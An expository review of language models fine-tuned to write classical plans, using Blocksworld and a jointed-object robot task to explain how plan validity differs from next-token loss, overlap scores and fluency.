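# Fluent text and valid plans: linguistic coherence as a proxy for logical coherence in language models fine-tuned to plan

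## Plans, planners and language models fine-tuned to plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Classical planners, programs that search through possible sequences, have done this since the early 1970s. More recently, researchers have also taken large language models that already write fluent text, trained them further on thousands of planning problems with their solutions, and had them write plans for new problems. This training rewards a model for matching the wording of correct plans but doesn't test whether the plans it writes work. It therefore leaves open how often a model that has become good at wording plans produces ones that work.

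### A planning problem and its solution

A planning problem consists of objects, the facts that hold at the start, a goal, and a set of actions. *Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022) describes classical planning as a simplified setting in which a single agent acts, every action has the same cost and a deterministic outcome, and the agent can observe the whole world. A fact is a statement about particular objects, such as "block C is on block A". A state is the set of all facts true at one moment, and any fact not in the set is false. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false.

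The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks one at a time. In one problem with three blocks, C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The table gives the preconditions and effects of Blocksworld's four actions, as stated in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025). A block is "clear" when it is free for the hand to grasp or for another block to rest on.

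| Action | Must hold before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up X | X on the table, X clear, hand empty | holding X | X on the table, X clear, hand empty |
| put down X | holding X | X on the table, X clear, hand empty | holding X |
| stack X on Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |
| unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

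Picking up a block from the table and unstacking it from another block are separate actions, although the movement looks the same. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) explains that the simplest planning notation does not allow "or" in a precondition, so one action cannot cover both cases.

Most planners take their input in the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain, a PDDL specification has two parts. A domain file defines the possible kinds of fact and the actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In a domain file, the last row of the table looks like this, with question marks in front of the variables:

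```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

Six actions solve the three-block problem:

| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table; hand empty |
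| 3 | pick up B | hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A on the table; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up A | hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B, B on C; hand empty |

Six is also the minimum, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

Gerald Sussman used this problem in the early 1970s to expose a weakness of planners that split a goal into parts and finished one part before starting the next. If such a planner starts with "A on B", it moves C off A and puts A on B, but then B is stuck under A and can't be moved onto C. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on C and leaves A under both blocks. In both cases, every move is legal and seems to make progress, but the planner still has to undo its own work.

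### How a classical planner finds a plan

A classical planner searches among states. In the three-block problem, the hand can do only two things at the start: unstack C from A or pick up B. Each choice leads to a new state with its own possible actions, and the planner keeps extending these branches until one reaches a state where the goal holds. The search gets harder as blocks are added, because three blocks have 13 possible arrangements and ten have about 59 million. Planners therefore use heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal, to choose which branch to extend next.

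Some planners can guarantee a shortest plan. Fast Downward, which Pallagani and colleagues used to produce their training data, does so in one of its configurations. Other planners are "satisficing" and accept any plan that reaches the goal. Both kinds compute the state after each action and consider only actions whose preconditions hold in that state. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model guarantees neither that its plans will work nor that it will find a plan when one exists, which are the guarantees planning researchers usually ask for.

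Blocksworld does not require much search. If the plan does not have to be short, the hand can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, a recipe that takes time proportional to the number of blocks. This recipe gives the six-step plan above. A model that does well on Blocksworld may be imitating the recipe, which is easier than imitating a search.

### How a language model writes a plan

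A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of about four characters each in OpenAI's GPT-3. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In next-token prediction, the standard way to train such models, a program adjusts the model to make the token that actually follows in the text more probable. These adjustments are meant to reduce the next-token loss, a score that is high when the model gives that token a low probability.

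Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. For planning, each example pairs a problem with a reference plan, usually one that a classical planner has found. The resulting fine-tuned planner takes a new problem as its opening text, or prompt, and continues from there.

A model that outputs probabilities still needs a rule for choosing tokens. Greedy decoding adds the most probable token to the text at each step, until it adds one that marks the end. It never looks ahead or removes a token, so if the first action comes out as "pick up B", that action stays in the plan and every later token is chosen to follow it. A classical planner keeps a list of current facts. The language model has no separate program to do this, so if it tracks where the blocks are, it has to do so in its internal activity.

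### From planner output to training text

*A Framework to Generate Neurosymbolic PDDL-compliant Planners* (Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni, March 2023) presented Teriyaki, a procedure for turning GPT-3 into a planner for robots. A journal article, *A framework for neurosymbolic robot action planning using large language models* (Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni, 2024), gave a fuller account. The setting was a robot and a person handling the same chain of jointed links, which either of them could bend. Whenever the person moves a joint, the robot's plan may be out of date, so the robot has to replan repeatedly, and the person notices each delay.

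They used two versions of the task. One combines grasping, rotating and releasing into a single action, which shortens the plans, and the other keeps the three separate. Both versions have conditional effects, which are changes that depend on the state and that the action's name doesn't show. For example, if the robot turns one link, all the links further down the chain turn with it.

To make the training set, Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni generated 9,000 random problems and gave them to Probe, a satisficing planner that quickly tries out single long sequences of actions. Probe failed on 124 of them. The plans it found all passed a check by VAL, which simulates a plan to test whether it works. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni used 8,000 of the resulting problem-plan pairs for training, the number OpenAI's documentation recommended aiming for, and the other 876 to monitor the training. A further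 1,000 solvable problems formed the test set.

Each training example is a pair of texts, a prompt and a completion. The prompt contains the initial state and the goal in PDDL and closes with a separator made of hash signs and blank lines. In the same format, the three-block problem would give this prompt:

```
(:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
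```

The completion is the plan, one action per line with a time stamp in front. The word END closes it, and generation stops when the model produces that word:

```
0.00100: (unstack c a)
0.00300: (put-down c)
0.00500: (pick-up b)
0.00700: (stack b c)
0.00900: (pick-up a)
0.01100: (stack a b)
END
```

The prompt omits the preconditions and effects of every action. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni assumed that GPT-3 could learn these from thousands of examples. They also wanted a short prompt, because the prompt and plan together had to fit into 2,048 tokens. They even removed facts that never change, such as which joint angles are next to each other.

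One of their examples shows how much this requires of the model. Three joints start at 315, 300 and 285 degrees, and the goal is to bring the first to 0 while the other two end where they began. The plan grasps the object, turns a link up by 45 degrees, releases it, grasps it again and turns a link down by 45 degrees. The second turn makes sense only if one knows that the first also swung the other two joints to 345 and 330 degrees. Neither the prompt nor the wording of the first turn states this.

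Other fine-tuned planners vary in whether their input includes the rules. Pallagani and colleagues, whose model Plansformer came shortly before Teriyaki, wrote every action's preconditions and effects into each problem and trained on 14,400 examples per domain. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), from the same Genoa group, supplied the whole domain file with the problem. They trained a much smaller open model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and kept the time stamps and the closing END. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) returned to the leaner format, with only the goal, the initial state and the actions. All of them trained their models by next-token prediction on plans from a classical planner or, in some of Emami and colleagues' runs, from a random walk through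 legal moves.

### Linguistic coherence as a proxy for logical coherence

Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni write that the training cost function "rewards linguistic coherence rather than planning validity". They conclude that training a planner this way means using linguistic coherence as a proxy for logical coherence, and they call this a hypothesis. In the 2023 version, they wrote "planning accuracy" instead of "planning validity".

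Linguistic coherence is how well a plan fits the patterns of the training text. Logical coherence means that each action agrees with the state left by the earlier ones, and that the whole plan agrees with the goal. Planning validity measures logical coherence as the percentage of a model's plans that a robot could carry out from the first action to the last and that end with the goal achieved. A plan can be linguistically coherent without being logically coherent. For example, deleting the second line of the six-step plan leaves "unstack C from A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B". Every action is well formed and comes from the reference plan, and the order is the same, but the plan fails at its second action because the hand is still holding C.

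Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni tested the hypothesis by stopping the training at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples and measuring plan validity each time, separately from token accuracy.

Low cost is a large part of why researchers accept such a proxy, even though classical planners exist and validators can determine exactly which plans work. A classical planner can solve random problems without human help, and a validator can discard any bad plans before training begins, so every plan the model learns to imitate at least works. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on one of the two robot tasks cost about $250 at the end of 2022. Belcamino and colleagues later used a similar automatic pipeline to produce 40,000 examples from ten domains.

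Training directly on validity is also difficult. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, note that a plan's validity is known only once the plan is complete, whereas next-token training gives feedback on each token. A reward for valid plans alone is therefore very sparse, and a model that rarely writes a valid plan gets almost no feedback. Belcamino and colleagues had this problem with a model that had not been fine-tuned on plans beforehand.

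Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni had a more speculative reason for optimism. They see a similarity between estimating the next token and estimating which action to try next, as a search heuristic does. On that view, fine-tuning teaches the model to approximate the heuristic of the planner that generated the examples. They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it.

The main attraction of a language model for the robot was that it could start sooner. A classical planner outputs only complete plans, while a language model writes the plan in order, so the robot can begin the first action as soon as that line is finished. On the task with bundled actions, this cut the average wait before the robot could start by about 61% compared with waiting for Probe's complete plan. The gain comes entirely from starting early, since the language model took longer to produce a complete plan, about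 9 seconds on average against Probe's 2, though the two ran on such different hardware that this comparison means little.

Starting early, however, means that the robot begins to move before there is a complete plan for a validator to check. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni therefore designed a monitor that uses VAL to confirm each action's preconditions just before the robot carries it out. The monitor can stop the robot from picking up B while it is still holding C. It cannot determine whether the remaining actions will reach the goal, so the model's fluency is the only evidence that they will.

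## What makes a plan valid

The monitor on Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni's robot checks the next action against the current state. A valid plan must pass that check at every step and end with the goal achieved. Planning researchers have defined both requirements precisely enough that a program can test them without human judgment.

### The formal definition

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, give a compact version. For an action a, write Pre(a) for its preconditions, Add(a) for the facts it makes true and Del(a) for the facts it makes false, and let S be the current state. The action is applicable in S if S contains every fact in Pre(a). Taking it leads to a successor state:

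```
succ(S, a) = (S \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)
```

That is, remove the facts that the action makes false, add the facts that it makes true, and leave the rest alone. The three-block problem starts in this state:

```
S0 = {C on A, A on table, B on table, B clear, C clear, hand empty}
```

Unstacking C from A requires "C on A", "C clear" and "hand empty", and S0 contains all three. The action removes those three facts and adds "holding C" and "A clear":

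```
S1 = {A on table, B on table, A clear, B clear, holding C}
```

A plan is executable if its first action is applicable in S0, its second in S1, and so on to the last. It is valid if it is executable and the final state contains every goal fact. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) also defines executability separately from reaching the goal. It notes that an executable plan produces exactly one sequence of states, called its trace. S0, the action rules and the plan therefore determine the final state.

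Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni put the two requirements more plainly. A plan must be "formally correct", and it must reach the goal state or a state compatible with it. Formal correctness means that each action's arguments fit both the domain file and the state in which the robot takes the action, so it rules out malformed actions as well as unmet preconditions. Compatible states count because a goal usually describes only part of a state. If the three-block problem had a fourth block D, a valid plan could leave D anywhere that didn't disturb the tower.

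### Five plans for one problem

Small changes to the six-action solution from the previous section can affect its validity in very different ways. If the fourth line reads "(stack b)" instead of "(stack b c)", the plan does not parse. In Blocksworld, "stack" takes two blocks, so this line doesn't name an action and a validator has nothing to simulate.

The other four plans parse. The table simulates them, with the situation after each action in brackets.

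| Step | C never put down | B left on the table | B lifted needlessly | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A (hand holds C) | unstack C from A (hand holds C) | pick up B (hand holds B) | unstack C from A (hand holds C) |
| 2 | pick up B (fails: hand not empty) | put down C (all blocks on table) | put down B (same as start) | put down C (all blocks on table) |
| 3 | | pick up A (hand holds A) | unstack C from A (hand holds C) | pick up B (hand holds B) |
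| 4 | | stack A on B (B and C on table) | put down C (all blocks on table) | stack B on C (A on table) |
| 5 | | | pick up B (hand holds B) | pick up A (hand holds A) |
| 6 | | | stack B on C (A on table) | stack A on B (tower complete) |
| 7 | | | pick up A (hand holds A) | |
| 8 | | | stack A on B (tower complete) | |
| Result | parses, not executable | executable, not valid | valid, not optimal | valid and optimal |

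These results can be ordered from weakest to strongest as parseable, executable, valid and optimal, and a plan at any level also meets the requirements of the levels below it. Sarrof and colleagues call a plan "incomplete" if it is executable but doesn't reach the goal, like the plan that leaves B on the table.

A plan's place on the ladder has little to do with how much of the correct text it contains. The plan that never puts C down is missing only one of the correct plan's lines, and the plan with the missing argument lacks only a single letter. The eight-action plan works even though it opens with two lines that the correct plan doesn't start with.

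### From one plan to a percentage

Validity is a property of one plan for one problem. Planning validity is a percentage over a test set, so it also depends on which problems the researchers include and what they count as a failure.

A rambling plan could hit GPT-3's token limit before reaching the goal, and Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni counted these plans as failures. There were 24 such failures among the 876 validation problems after training on 500 examples, and only one after training on 8,000.

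Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni dropped problems that the classical planner, Probe, couldn't solve, so their validation score covers only problems that Probe could solve. Probe had failed on only about 1.4% of the random problems, too few to change the score much. When they compared the models with Probe on the test set, they counted a missing plan as a failure for Probe and gave it 98.6%. This seems inconsistent with their statement that they had checked that Probe could solve every test problem, which should have made its score 100%. The figure equals Probe's success rate on the original 9,000 problems, so it may come from there.

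### Actions whose effects depend on the state

In Blocksworld, an action's name and arguments determine everything it changes. But the jointed object needs conditional effects, because Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni measured each joint's angle relative to a fixed direction instead of the neighbouring link. They chose this representation because they expected it to be hard for both the classical planner and the language model.

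When the robot turns a link, each later joint's new angle depends on its old angle, as in "if joint 2 is at 300 degrees, it is now at 345 degrees". Sarrof and colleagues define an action with conditional effects as having several pairs of Add and Del sets, each with its own condition. Exactly one condition holds in any state, and the successor function uses that condition's pair.

The example from the previous section, in which joint 1 has to reach 0 degrees while the other two end where they began, runs as follows:

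| | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 315° | 300° | 285° |
| After turning the first link up by 45° | 0° | 345° | 330° |
| After turning the next link down by 45° | 0° | 300° | 285° |

A plan that ignored the conditional effects could stop after the first turn, since joint 1 is then at 0 degrees and no line of the plan mentions moving the other joints. It would be executable but leave two joints 45 degrees off. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni more often describe this error as a failure of executability. After 500 training examples, a very common mistake was a reasonable action with reasonable arguments whose preconditions were not met because an earlier turn had indirectly moved a joint.

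To remove conditional effects from a domain, Fox and Long replace an action that has a conditional effect with two copies. One requires the condition and includes the effect, and the other requires the condition to be false and omits the effect. With n independent conditional effects, this can produce 2ⁿ copies. Nebel (2000), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, proved that no compact translation can remove conditional effects if plans may grow only in proportion to their original length.

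Sarrof and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They used Lights Out, a game on a five-by-five grid in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. In one version "press" had conditional effects, and in the other it was split into a separate action for every on/off combination of the lights it affects, giving 8 actions for a corner light and 32 for a light with four neighbours. They trained small transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions, each followed by a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", then had them judge plans of up to 200 actions. The transformers did no better than chance with conditional effects, but generalised perfectly to the longer plans with the split actions.

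The difference is how much of the state can be worked out from the text. When every listed effect changes the state, counting shows whether a fact is true. The count starts at 1 if the fact held initially and 0 if not, goes up by 1 for each action that made it true, and goes down by 1 for each that made it false. Blocksworld and the split version of Lights Out both have this property. In the Blocksworld plan that never puts C down, "hand empty" starts at 1 and drops to 0 with the first action, so "pick up B" is not applicable. In Lights Out with conditional effects, a light's state depends on whether an odd or even number of earlier presses affected it, and Sarrof and colleagues' theory predicts that transformers won't learn to track this over plans longer than those in training.

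In their experiment, the models had to judge plans immediately, without working through the states in writing. The experiment still supports Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni's expectation about the jointed object, where a late joint's angle is the sum of all the turns before it, resetting to 0 at 360 degrees.

### What VAL checks and what checking costs

VAL, the validator that Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni used, dates from the third International Planning Competition in 2002, whose entrants produced several thousand plans. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) explain in *VAL* that it takes a domain, a problem and a plan, then simulates the plan action by action, testing preconditions and applying effects, and finally tests the goal. They also wanted it to settle what the rules of PDDL mean. Few people read a formal definition closely, and a proof that a planner produces only valid plans relies on its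 developers' own interpretation. A shared validator checks every planner's plans against the same interpretation.

VAL requires the competition's plan format, which is why Teriyaki's plans carry time stamps. Under Fox and Long's rules, the time stamps determine the order of the actions, regardless of the order of the lines, and actions with the same stamp happen at once. If a model gave "put down C" and "pick up B" the same stamp, VAL would test both in the state where the hand still holds C, and the plan would fail. One wrong digit in a time stamp can therefore make a plan invalid even when all the actions are correct and listed in the right order.

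In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. It can also identify the failed action and list the facts that would have to change. For the plan that never puts C down, its advice would be to make "hand empty" true before "pick up B", without naming the action that achieves this. Howey and colleagues point out that finding suitable repairs is, in the worst case, as hard as planning itself.

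Checking a plan, by contrast, takes little computation. For the correct six-action plan, a validator looks up 14 preconditions and two goal facts and makes 27 changes to the state. A plan twice as long takes roughly twice as much work, because the validator checks only the actions in the plan.

A planner has to search among possible plans, and their number grows rapidly with the size of the problem. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves them all, though nobody has proved it.

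Bylander's argument for why memory suffices also shows why planning can take so long. To check whether a plan of at most N actions leads from one state to another, the computer tries every possible state as a halfway point and checks whether each half can be completed in at most N/2 actions. It repeats this until the halves are single actions. It needs to store only about log N states at a time, but it may have to go through all the possible halfway points again and again. Simplifying the actions doesn't help much, since the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

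Bylander's result covers planning in general, but some domains are much easier. He counts a slightly modified Blocksworld among the easy cases because the unstack-and-rebuild recipe solves it, so a fine-tuned model that solves Blocksworld problems has not overcome the difficulty he proved for planning in general. Checking a plan is also fast only relative to the plan's length. For some problems, even the shortest plan is exponentially long, and just reading it takes too long.

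Optimality is the strictest standard, and simulation alone can't establish it. Simulating the eight-action plan shows that it works, but not that a six-action plan exists. Proving a plan optimal requires ruling out every shorter one, and Bylander cites proofs that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even in Blocksworld, which means that no known method does it quickly in all cases. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni report validity as a pass or fail for each plan, and average plan length separately.

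### Is validity too strict?

Huang and colleagues object that a plan of 30 actions with one mistake scores zero for validity, the same as gibberish, so a training method could improve a model's plans considerably without raising the model's score. They therefore also report the percentage of plans that are executable.

The share of plans that are executable helps locate a failure. If few are executable, the model is failing to track the state. If many are executable but few are valid, the plans follow the rules without reaching the goal. In one of Huang and colleagues' training set-ups, all the plans for two unfamiliar domains were executable but none was valid.

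However, executability is a poor measure of how close a plan comes to working. An empty plan is executable, so Huang and colleagues count only plans with more than three actions. Picking up B, putting it down, and then repeating both actions would still pass. A plan that fails at its thirtieth action also scores the same as one that fails at its first.

Partial credit for the goal has a similar problem. The plan that leaves B on the table makes the mistake Sussman used this example to expose. It achieves one of the two goal facts, but the robot still needs six actions to reach the full goal afterward, as many as at the start.

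If a robot's monitor checks only preconditions, a rise in executability alone could make failures harder to notice, because an executable plan that misses the goal never triggers the monitor. So although executability is useful for diagnosis, validity remains the measure of whether a plan works. Any plan that works is valid, even if it looks nothing like the reference plan.

### Valid for the wrong problem

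The opposite objection is that validity is too weak, because a plan is judged against a formal problem that may misstate the task. Suppose someone describes the three-block task in English, and a program translates it into PDDL but drops "B on C" from the goal. The plan that leaves B on the table is then valid. VAL would correctly accept it, but the person would not get the tower they asked for.

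Some translation errors are easy to detect because they make the problem unsolvable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, describe a delivery problem that lists the package, the truck and the destination but omits the connection between two locations. It parses and looks plausible, but the truck can't move, so a planner finds no solution. The dropped goal fact is more dangerous because it leaves a problem that is solvable, and even easier than the intended one.

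In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured how often accepted translations differ from the intended problem. They used GPT-4.1 mini to translate English descriptions into PDDL problems, with up to two rounds of repair. They accepted a translation if it parsed and fitted the domain file, a planner solved it, VAL validated the plan, and a language model critic judged the translation faithful. They then compared each translation with a reference version that the repair process had not used.

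| Problems | Accepted | Matched the reference | Accepted without an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, a set of classical problems | 58.3% | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| Problems with time or numerical quantities | 73.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% |

Both rows come from runs with one worked example in the prompt. Further runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also showed frequent acceptance and less reliable agreement with the reference.

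Rosa and colleagues stress that a mismatch is not always an error, because one task can have several correct encodings. Their comparison ignores object names but otherwise requires the same facts, goal and quantity to optimise. On the Planetarium problems, they also ran a more tolerant test of whether two versions mean the same thing. It also gave 41.7%, so many of the mismatches there are probably real differences in meaning. They had no such test for the problems with time or numbers, so the 66.7-point gap may considerably overstate the number of unfaithful translations.

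The critic did not reliably distinguish faithful translations from unfaithful ones. Rosa and colleagues judged 24 translations themselves against the English descriptions. The critic had accepted 12 of these, 3 of which were unfaithful, and rejected the other 12, 8 of which were faithful. It agreed with the human judgement in 13 of the 24 cases, barely better than chance.

Even a faithful translation can rest on a model of the world that is too crude. Howey and colleagues worked on plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charged from sunlight while its instruments drew power. A model that updates the charge only when an activity starts or ends can miss a dip below the safe minimum in between. Howey and colleagues extended VAL to calculate the charge as a continuous curve, so that it could reject plans that would have passed under a cruder model.

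For fine-tuned planners, this objection affects practical use more than test scores. Their test problems are usually generated in PDDL, so there is no original task that the PDDL could misstate, and a validity score measures what it is meant to measure. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni state that they assume flawless perception. On a real robot, cameras supply the initial state, and a valid plan can fail on the actual object if a joint is recorded at 300 degrees when it is at 315.

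## What linguistic coherence means for a plan

Linguistic coherence is how well a plan fits other text, so it depends on the comparison text and the measure of fit, whereas a validator needs only the plan and the problem to check whether the plan is valid. For a fine-tuned planner, the basic measure of fit is next-token loss, because training reduces it.

### The next-token loss

Let x be the prompt, which includes the initial state and the goal, and let r1, r2, ..., rn be the tokens of the reference plan. At each position, the model gives some probability p to the token that the reference has there. The loss on this example is:

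```
L = −[ log p(r1 | x) + log p(r2 | x, r1) + ... + log p(rn | x, r1, ..., rn−1) ]
```

A term is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

Every term conditions on the reference's earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else, which is called teacher forcing. If the model gives "a" the highest probability where the reference has "c", it still receives "c" as input when it predicts the next token. When the model writes a plan for a new problem, it has no reference, so each token depends on the model's own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that debates about next-token prediction often confuse these two situations.

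Two other common measures are calculated from the same probabilities. Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the reference token is the model's most probable one, again given the true earlier tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, L/n. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every reference token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that its average loss was the same as if it had split the probability equally between the reference token and one other at every position.

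The six-action plan for the three-block problem has 16 tokens, counting each word and the closing END as one token and leaving out the time stamps. A model might give 15 of them a probability of 0.99 each but, at the last word of "stack b c", give 0.45 to "c" and 0.55 to "a". Its total loss is then about 0.95, its perplexity is 1.06 and its token accuracy is 94%. With greedy decoding, however, it writes "stack b a". This puts B on A, so the next action, "pick up A", fails unless the model first takes B off again.

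The loss has no term for preconditions, the state after each action or whether the plan reaches the goal. The initial state and the goal appear only as text in the prompt. A probability of 0.45 for the correct token therefore adds the same amount to the loss wherever the token occurs. In Teriyaki's format, changing the time stamp 0.00700 to 0.00800 would leave the order of the actions intact and the plan valid, but a probability of 0.45 for the correct digit would add as much to the loss as a probability of 0.45 for the correct place to put B. Validity affects training only through the choice of reference plans.

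### Four things that "fluent" can mean

A plan can be fluent in the sense that it has the correct format. "Stack b a" has the correct format because it names a real action and two real blocks.

A plan can also be fluent in the sense that the model assigns it a high probability. This probability is measured on the plan the model generates, whereas the training loss is measured on the reference plan. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used this probability in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* to choose among several plans a model had generated for the same task. They kept the plan with the highest average log-probability per token, since a simple sum would have favoured short plans.

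The most probable text is not always the best plan. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni normally used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. When they used a setting that discourages the model from reusing tokens, planning validity seemed to rise by 1 or 2%. They had not studied this effect closely and left the setting off in their tests, so it is only a hint.

A third meaning is overlap with a reference plan, which researchers measure with two scores borrowed from other language tasks. BLEU, from machine translation, averages the shares of the generated text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures how much of the reference reappears in the generated text. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts,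 even if other words come between them.

Pallagani and colleagues reported both for Plansformer, but noted that these measures have "no direct intuition in automated planning" and tested validity separately with VAL. The scores also depend heavily on the measure chosen. For T5, a general language model that they had not fine-tuned on plans, 70% of the generated words matched the reference under ROUGE-L, but those words covered only 16% of the reference.

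The fourth meaning is plausibility to a human reader. Only people can assess this, and their judgments depend on what they know about the task and how carefully they check the plan.

### Where overlap goes wrong

Like the plan that never puts C down, the plan with "stack b a" fails although it is nearly identical to the reference. A valid plan can also have low overlap with the reference. Suppose five vans each have one parcel to deliver. Each delivery takes three actions, such as "load parcel1 van1", "drive van1 house1" and "unload parcel1 van1", and no delivery affects another. If the deliveries happen one at a time, k of them can happen in k! orders, which is 120 for five deliveries. If actions from different deliveries can be interleaved, there are more than 168 million valid orders.

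Suppose the reference completes the five deliveries in order, one at a time. The table gives overlap scores for the failed Blocksworld plan and two valid delivery plans, each compared with its own reference. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Valid? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld plan with "stack b a" | no | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Deliveries in reverse order | yes | 0.47 | 0.91 |
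| Load all vans, then drive all, then unload all | yes | 0.47 | 0.58 |

ROUGE-L scores the failed plan far above both valid ones. Reversing the deliveries has little effect on BLEU because it compares only sequences of up to four words, and most of these stay intact when whole deliveries change places. The BLEU score is much lower when the vans take turns, although that plan works just as well.

The next-token loss has a similar problem. Suppose the reference plans list the five deliveries in a random order, and a model has learned to give each of the 120 orders the same probability. Every plan it writes is valid. Its loss on any reference is log 120, or about 4.8, which over 46 tokens gives a perplexity of 1.11. The model that stacks B on the wrong block has a better perplexity, 1.06. If the planner that wrote the references always used the same order, a model could lower its loss by learning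 that order, but its plans would be no more valid.

People's plans vary in the same way. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues compared plans that different people had written for the same household task, measuring overlap by the longest series of steps that two plans had in common. No two plans overlapped by more than 49%.

Using several references partly solves this problem. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, consider a single reference too strict, so they generate up to five valid plans per problem and compare the model's plan with the most similar one. This makes the comparison fairer to unusual plans, but a plan with a high score can still fail. In one of their examples, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote a four-action Blocksworld plan that shared two actions with the closest valid plan, in the same order. The plan failed at its first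 action, picking up a block from the table, because the block was on top of another block.

Armony and colleagues prompted eight models, including Gemma 4, for plans without fine-tuning the models. Most of the models were current in mid-2026. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% failed at the first action.

Some evaluators now explicitly warn against judging a plan by its overlap with a reference plan. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) uses a language model to judge plans and instructs it to check for "Solvability," not "Similarity". It also gives the model an expert's plan, but only as one example of a valid solution.

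### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova et al., 2024) makes a related distinction for language in general, between formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, and functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in real situations. Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, social understanding and keeping track of a changing situation. For example, formal competence is enough to know that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", not "is", but working out where the keys are after someone has moved them takes functional competence.

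Mahowald and colleagues support the distinction with evidence from the human brain. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still play chess. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that good language does not imply good thinking, and that learning to predict the next word gives a model formal competence but not necessarily functional competence.

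In a plan, giving "stack" two blocks is a matter of form, but knowing whether the second block is clear requires tracking the state of the blocks. In these terms, Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni hypothesize that a model trained to get the form of plans right will also learn to track the state.

One objection is that the two kinds of competence are hard to separate in this training text. Every reference plan is valid, so "pick up" never occurs while the hand is full. The rule that the hand must be empty is therefore also a regularity of the text, and a model that had learned all such regularities would have learned to track the state. Mahowald and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim that functional competence is out of reach for models trained on text, and they note that fine-tuning on a task often improves it. A fine-tuned planner may track the state, but the distinction implies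 that its command of the form is only weak evidence that it does.

A second objection concerns what happens inside the models. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied how five language models do ten tasks, five formal and five functional. For each task they found a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task with the rest disabled.

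If models had a language system like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should share many components with one another and few with the circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between formal and functional circuits, but also little among the formal circuits. In a different test, circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, which gives the distinction some support. Hanna and colleagues also mention researchers who doubt that formal and functional language use are separable even in people.

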